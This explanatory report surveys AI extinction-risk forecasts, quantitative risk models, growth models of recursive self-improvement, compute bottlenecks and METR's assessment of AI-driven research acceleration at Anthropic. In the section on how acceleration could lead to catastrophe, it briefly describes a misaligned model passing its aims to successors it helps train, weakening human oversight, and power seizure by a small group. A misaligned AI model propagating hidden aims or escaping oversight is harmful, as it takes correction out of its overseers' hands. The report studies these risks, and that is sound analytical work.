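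These figures are medians, so they don't show how much people disagreed. In the largest survey on the question, from 2023, researchers asked AI scientists for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

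In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on 38 short-term questions that have since resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so nobody's track record yet shows whose extinction forecasts to trust.

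Forecasts of timing have had a similar problem. In April and May 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Some insiders expect much faster change. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports. The LEAP survey also asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed in May, the evaluator METR had already measured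 3.1 hours for a preview of one Anthropic model.

Survey estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before an event on the subject. Their mean was 50.5%, three times that of the AI scientists, but they had chosen to attend an event about extinction and so were not a random sample.

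The wording of survey questions matters too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the viewpoint of people who already expect doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings.

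Some surveys measure tolerance instead of probability. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the 111 national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would accept for the sake of global AI leadership. According to MIT Sloan, catastrophic AI risks came out far above standard tolerability thresholds in a study of 272 experts, which the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) also describes. Someone could give either answer and still think catastrophe quite unlikely, because most people tolerate very little risk of mass death.

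Individual estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these would be meaningless because they differ in time frame and conditions.

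Agreement between estimates isn't always good evidence either. When Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, their median answer was 10% and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the scientists'. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, so their agreement adds almost no new evidence.

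### Are such numbers any use for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a forecast: counting similar past events, as insurers do; calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path; and personal judgement. They argue that only personal judgement is available for extinction by AI, which has no similar past events and no such theory. Nobody can check that judgement, because it would take hundreds of comparable cases to tell whether 1% or 0.1% is the right forecast, and there will never be more than one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government should give citizens reasons they can examine before it restricts what they do, and that a number from someone's intuition is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense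 whether the risk is high or low.

One reply is that nobody can avoid probabilities, because a government that does nothing about a risk is already acting as if the risk were small. It may as well state how small it thinks the risk is. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) argues more generally that assigning likelihoods, and updating them as news arrives, can help whenever people must act under uncertainty.

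Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues observe that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the model was clearly wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Others reply that policy doesn't need precise estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* holds that even a 5% chance that AI kills everyone should cause extreme alarm, so it hardly matters whether the true figure is 5% or 50%. The same page criticizes how people use these numbers. Some give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. Listeners who mistake the second view for the first may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster.

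Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about extinction. The reply about precision works only if 5% is a trustworthy minimum, and the superforecasters' median was less than a tenth of that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much weaker for the early steps of a pathway, because events such as cyberattacks happen every day and analysts can count them.

### Quantitative risk models

The most developed models start with cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, break the yearly damage from one type of attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

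Suppose that 100 groups each make five attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts per group to eight, and the success rate to 3%. Each of these factors has less than doubled, but the expected damage has risen to $72 million a year. A company that tested only the success rate would have missed most of the increase.

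The full method has six steps. The modellers choose representative scenarios, divide each into factors, and estimate the damage if little or no AI were involved. They then pick measurable indicators, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how much a given score would change each factor. The experts use a version of the Delphi method, in which they estimate separately, compare their reasons and then revise. Finally, a computer draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible damage.

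The result is a claim that a regulator could use, such as a 90% chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if a model passes a certain score. American aviation rules already work this way, requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' capability thresholds, by contrast, limit what a model can do but include no estimate of how much harm would follow.

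The inputs still rest on little evidence. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used the Delphi process with cybersecurity experts for only one scenario, and experimented with language models as substitute estimators to produce larger numbers of estimates. Kauk's models agreed closely with one another, so a narrow range from such estimators shouldn't inspire much confidence. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid false precision by using bands that each span orders of magnitude.

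Murray and colleagues intend their method for all four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, including loss of control, although they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks. They do not claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Gradual disempowerment is one such risk, and for now the case for it rests mainly on argument and trends.

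## Recursive self-improvement: how the feedback loop would work

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If the loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. Economists have an equation for this loop, so people who disagree about it can identify which number they disagree about, whereas gradual disempowerment has no agreed mathematical model.

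### From Good's machine to automated research

The mathematician I. J. Good was the first to describe the idea, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one. Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

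Even if every machine can design a better one, each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find. The argument therefore needs another assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems (passage reproduced in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

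The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a numerical example of the loop in 1985, which Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps this going. After the first doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. The claim is only that such a curve might fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of abilities, before progress reaches some limit. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity.

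In the loop that researchers discuss today, many copies of a model would do the work of an AI company's research staff by writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Unlike Good's machine, these systems would have to surpass people only at AI research, not at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, concentrates on software, meaning better algorithms, data and code. A company can start using an improved model to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

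### Assistance, automation and explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026) notes that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous research or for growth faster than exponential. Jack Clark of Anthropic separates a "prosaic" version, in which AI labs become steadily more productive, from a "maximalist" one, in which a system designs its own successor. Distinguishing three situations clears up much of the confusion.

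With AI assistance, people still direct the research and AI speeds up parts of it. Suppose a lab needs twelve months to produce each new model, and AI tools cut this to nine. If the next model also takes nine months, the lab is faster than before but isn't accelerating.

With full automation, AI could do all the research without people, but progress would not necessarily be fast. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whom Cunningham quotes, uses "adequacy" for the earliest point at which machines can just barely keep a sector producing by themselves. At a later milestone, "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity.

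In an intelligence explosion, each improvement shortens the wait for the next. The lab's models might take nine months to produce one improvement, six months for the next, and four for the one after that. Full automation of AI research makes this acceleration much easier but doesn't guarantee it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if progress never accelerates after that.

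AI could speed up research more than modestly because a company could run far more AI researchers than the number of people it employs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) every day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research ability would cost about as much to run as today's models, which may well be wrong for the first systems that reach that level.

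### The growth model

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers helps. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and doubling the staff less than doubles the speed of progress.

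If the human staff stays fixed, L is constant and the growth rate of A, (dA/dt)/A, is proportional to A^(−β). This rate falls as A rises, so progress slows unless the company keeps hiring.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Better software supplies more researchers but leaves them with harder problems, so the growth rate rises only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

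Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last when r is 1.2, and 15% more when r is 0.8.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten together | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

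Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in every column. The three cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year or so, because the second doubling takes 6.9 months in the slowest case and 5.2 in the fastest. By the tenth doubling, the lab in the fastest case is improving its software twelve times as fast as the lab in the slowest.

### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1. An earlier economic model of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), also uses a value above 1, about 1.25, taken from a 2024 study of software in areas such as computer vision and computer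 chess.

Chan and colleagues average across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than today.

A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, since it would mean that doubling the staff multiplies progress by 2.6. Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1 because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. Something else may have been driving progress. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues accept that some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same r delays the tenfold speed-up only from 17 months to about 23, so a possible error in r is the greater worry.

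Other flaws could bias the estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill counted as researchers the people who published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, though the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently they can run one. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including these would raise r. Whatever its value now, r must eventually fall below 1, because physical limits cap how good software can get on a given computer.

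### When AI can do only some of the work

In the model, a better AI system is equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

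AI has to become cheaper to run and able to do new kinds of task, and both have to happen quickly. If it becomes cheaper to run but can't do new kinds of task, the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. If it can do new kinds of task but is no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same computers over more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both values to exceed 1. AI doesn't have to take over every task for this to happen, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

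Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), using METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations that sampled each input from its range of uncertainty. This figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also assumes that computing power for experiments never runs short, which many sceptics dispute.

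### The compute bottleneck

AI research is experimental. However clever researchers are, they often have to run an idea on a large computer to find out whether it works. If the number of computers stays the same, millions of extra researchers may end up waiting to use them.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

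Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power ("compute"), and L is research labour. The two halves give the inputs equal weight. The number ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −1 that ceiling is 2, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32.

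As an example of ρ = −1, suppose each experiment takes one day of thinking and then one day of computer time. Infinitely fast thinkers would eliminate the first day but not the second, so the work would go at most twice as fast.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | Pace at ρ = −1 | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
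| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 4.9 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 5.6 times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 5.7 times | 32 times |

Economists base their case for a strong bottleneck on measurements from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, sets out this case and then argues against it. Estimates of ρ for labour and capital range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The research group Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a value of roughly −0.4, and argued that at that value a software explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

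The lab could not stay at the ceiling either, because ideas keep getting harder to find after extra labour stops helping, and progress slows again. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that with a negative ρ, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

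Forethought gives several replies:

- In the manufacturing studies the ratio of labour to capital often varied only about twofold, and an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more.
- Those studies measured the effect of more workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, probably because firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days.
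- Labs could spend the extra labour on designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early, or finding improvements that need little computing power.
- A low ceiling is hard to believe. At ρ = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold.

The point about manufacturing is sound, but it weakens the evidence for a strong bottleneck without showing that the bottleneck is weak. The last reply depends on intuition, and Forethought admits that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

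The liveliest dispute is over which input is scarce. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same computers, so a fixed supply of computers doesn't fix the number of experiments. Sceptics answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency doesn't increase the number of those because it makes the largest models bigger in the same proportion. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of near-frontier experiments fell. That number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power.

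Whitfill and Wu tested both views on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of computing power and staff changed as relative prices changed. When they treated raw computing power as the input, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58. Anything above 1 means that labour can replace compute and there is no ceiling. When they used near-frontier experiments instead, the elasticity was close to zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. They had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The result clearly depends on the choice of input, but the study can't show which choice is right.

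Newer evidence counts against the strongest bottlenecks. After METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up, Davidson argued that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace there without hitting a compute limit. A doubling would take unlimited labour at ρ = −1, but only about 5.2 times as much labour at ρ = −0.4 and about 4.5 times at ρ = −0.2, so it hardly distinguishes a moderate bottleneck from a weak one. Davidson still considers later bottlenecks plausible. In the 2025 note, he had put a 10–40% chance on an explosion that raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

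### How quickly the loop can turn

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if each discovery helped with the next one instantly. In practice, a lab has to design, train and test a model before that model can do research. Ord calls the time this loop takes the "generation time" and compares the loop to audio feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to travel that distance each time.

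In Solomonoff's example, the generation time halves with every round, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, the curve cannot reach infinity, however large the gain from each round. Long training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though a lab can also keep improving a model it has already trained. Ord does not rule out an explosion, because growth could still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time. For example, a company might release four models a year, each a far bigger jump than the last.

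A shortage of data could slow the loop too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from checking which ones succeed. Results in biology can't be checked as quickly, so AI might improve faster at AI research than at medicine. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions of this kind to make progress level off eventually, in an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the frictions will start to matter.

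### How acceleration could lead to catastrophe

A faster research loop could leave people with less time and less ability to prevent harm from the other pathways, though it is not harmful by itself.

Safety work often takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose a government needs three months to test a model and decide whether to restrict it. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, those three months would bring two and a half years of progress at the current rate, and the model would be long out of date by the time the government decided. Ord adds that bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful AI before very powerful AI arrives.

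Faster research won't speed up every defence equally. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace because both are mostly digital.

Acceleration also widens the gap between competitors. If two labs both follow the r = 1.2 column above, with one six months behind the other, the leader's software is at first twice as good. After 35 months the leader has completed ten doublings and its rival seven, so the leader's software is eight times as good. With steady exponential growth, it would still be only twice as good. A lead like this could let a state turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, and rivals who saw that coming might attack first. Such a lead could also help a small group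 inside a company or government seize power.

Oversight may weaken at the same time. As AI takes over the research, people have fewer chances to notice problems and may eventually lose the expertise to recognise them. Other AI systems could check the work, but Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem. In the worst case, a misaligned model that helps to train its successors could pass its aims on to them, and Ord points out that a single such model could corrupt every later one. The people in charge would then be approving results they no longer understood.

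Some of these dangers do not require r to be above 1. Davidson thinks society could not handle even the two- or threefold speed-up he expects from automation alone. But faster AI research could also speed up safety research, and the need for physical experiments, materials and regulatory approval might still delay very capable AI's effects outside the laboratory. Ord suggests that companies or governments could slow the loop by limiting how much capabilities may grow each month or requiring pauses at set levels. A lab that slowed down alone would give its rivals time to catch up, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to verify that everyone keeps to an agreed pace.

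## Recursive self-improvement: what has been measured and when it might happen

The growth model can't show whether the loop has already started, and AI companies keep private most of the data that could. The best public evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

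### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

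Including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raises the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. The results from public models alone could reflect one large jump with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this explanation no longer works when the internal models are included.

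METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. A rate of 1.9 means the index rose as much in one year as it previously would have in almost two.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
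| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not, for example, the choice of which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later speed-up look larger. Not everyone on METR's team agreed on the overall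 figure of two.

All of these numbers concern well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. The best models also already score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, so the index may soon no longer distinguish between models that differ slightly in ability.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so bigger training runs could not explain the change. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement in which Anthropic, after interviewing the people involved, credited human research for the jump to Mythos Preview. Employees also disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

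According to Brinsa, one researcher said in the interviews that the team once left some ideas untested because writing the code for each could take up to two days, and that with AI it now tests many more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". In the previous section's terms, Anthropic has large-scale AI assistance but not full automation.

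Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Ruling out training compute leaves another kind, the computers on which researchers test their ideas. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more of these machines so that the extra ideas don't have to wait. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

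If effective labour doubles and Anthropic doubles its research computers to match, software progress also doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If hiring supplies a fifth of the extra labour, AI's share of the gain falls to 44%. Tadepalli's own estimate is also below 50%, which he argues is a reason to favour regulations that restrict R&D compute.

This objection matters for an intelligence explosion because, if half the acceleration came from buying more computers, the software loop alone is weaker than METR's headline result suggests.

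### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but readers can't see its analysis of the specific bottlenecks it considered.

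Anthropic said it had cut confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, because a report that helped competitors move faster would worsen the problem it described. But withholding the details also suits a company that wants to protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous.

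Midway through the process, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

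The conclusion may still be right despite the redactions, and METR's team saw much more than the index. But outsiders can examine only the index, which by itself is compatible with either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

### Anthropic's threshold

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for the research threshold in Anthropic's policy. First, the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the automation of AI research, rather than something like more computing power, must be a plausible cause.

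Anthropic's statements moved closer to this threshold over several months. In April, it said that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Its public risk report in August said that AI made research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude, Anthropic's model, was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products. The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. Brinsa says METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

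Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models as low in August 2026, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

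METR had already objected to Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research, and so create danger, well before it fully automated the work.

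In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on expected models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

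Both readings are defensible. The policy's baseline is the fastest earlier period, while METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been slow. If only the acceleration caused by AI should count, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the figure at about 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The dispute doesn't affect whether the threshold applies, because an expected doubling is enough.

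### From faster coding to faster research

Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure than a twofold speedup. Employees voted in the company's chat software in October, and on average they said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Such a trial would now be hard to run. When METR (2026) tried again in late 2025, developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the remaining tasks were no longer typical. In a later survey, METR (2026) separated speed from value, because people who use AI often take on extra jobs that wouldn't have been worth doing without it. Someone who finishes twelve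 such jobs in a day may feel twelve times faster but produce little more of what the employer needs.

Kwa, also at METR, started from output instead of opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa used a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

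research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, an eightfold rise in code output, with everything else unchanged, multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Kwa found that changing it makes surprisingly little difference.

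| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If coding is a poor substitute for researchers' other work, they spend less time on it as it gets faster and more on the rest of the job. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI sped up each hour of coding enormously. If coding is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output.

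The estimate's weak point is that AI tends to write more lines of code than a person would for the same purpose. In the early 2025 trial, developers with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code. Correcting by a value in the middle of that range, and allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, such as elaborate displays that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times and notes that others at METR disagree.

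Even 2.8 times the labour would not double the pace of research, because research also needs computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, that much labour gives 1.77 times the progress, and doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour.

Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling and gets a much larger number. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better software, so software must have improved about two to three times as fast to double the total. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost needed after several months is higher, perhaps ten times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that it fits the staff's own figure of 12. That agreement is weak support for the estimate, because staff were asked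 how quickly they did their own tasks, and because Cotra's number depends on AI having caused nearly all of the acceleration.

### Tasks that nobody can grade automatically

METR is best known for its chart of "time horizons", which shows the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length doubled about every seven months on the original 2025 chart, and more recently it has doubled about every four. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

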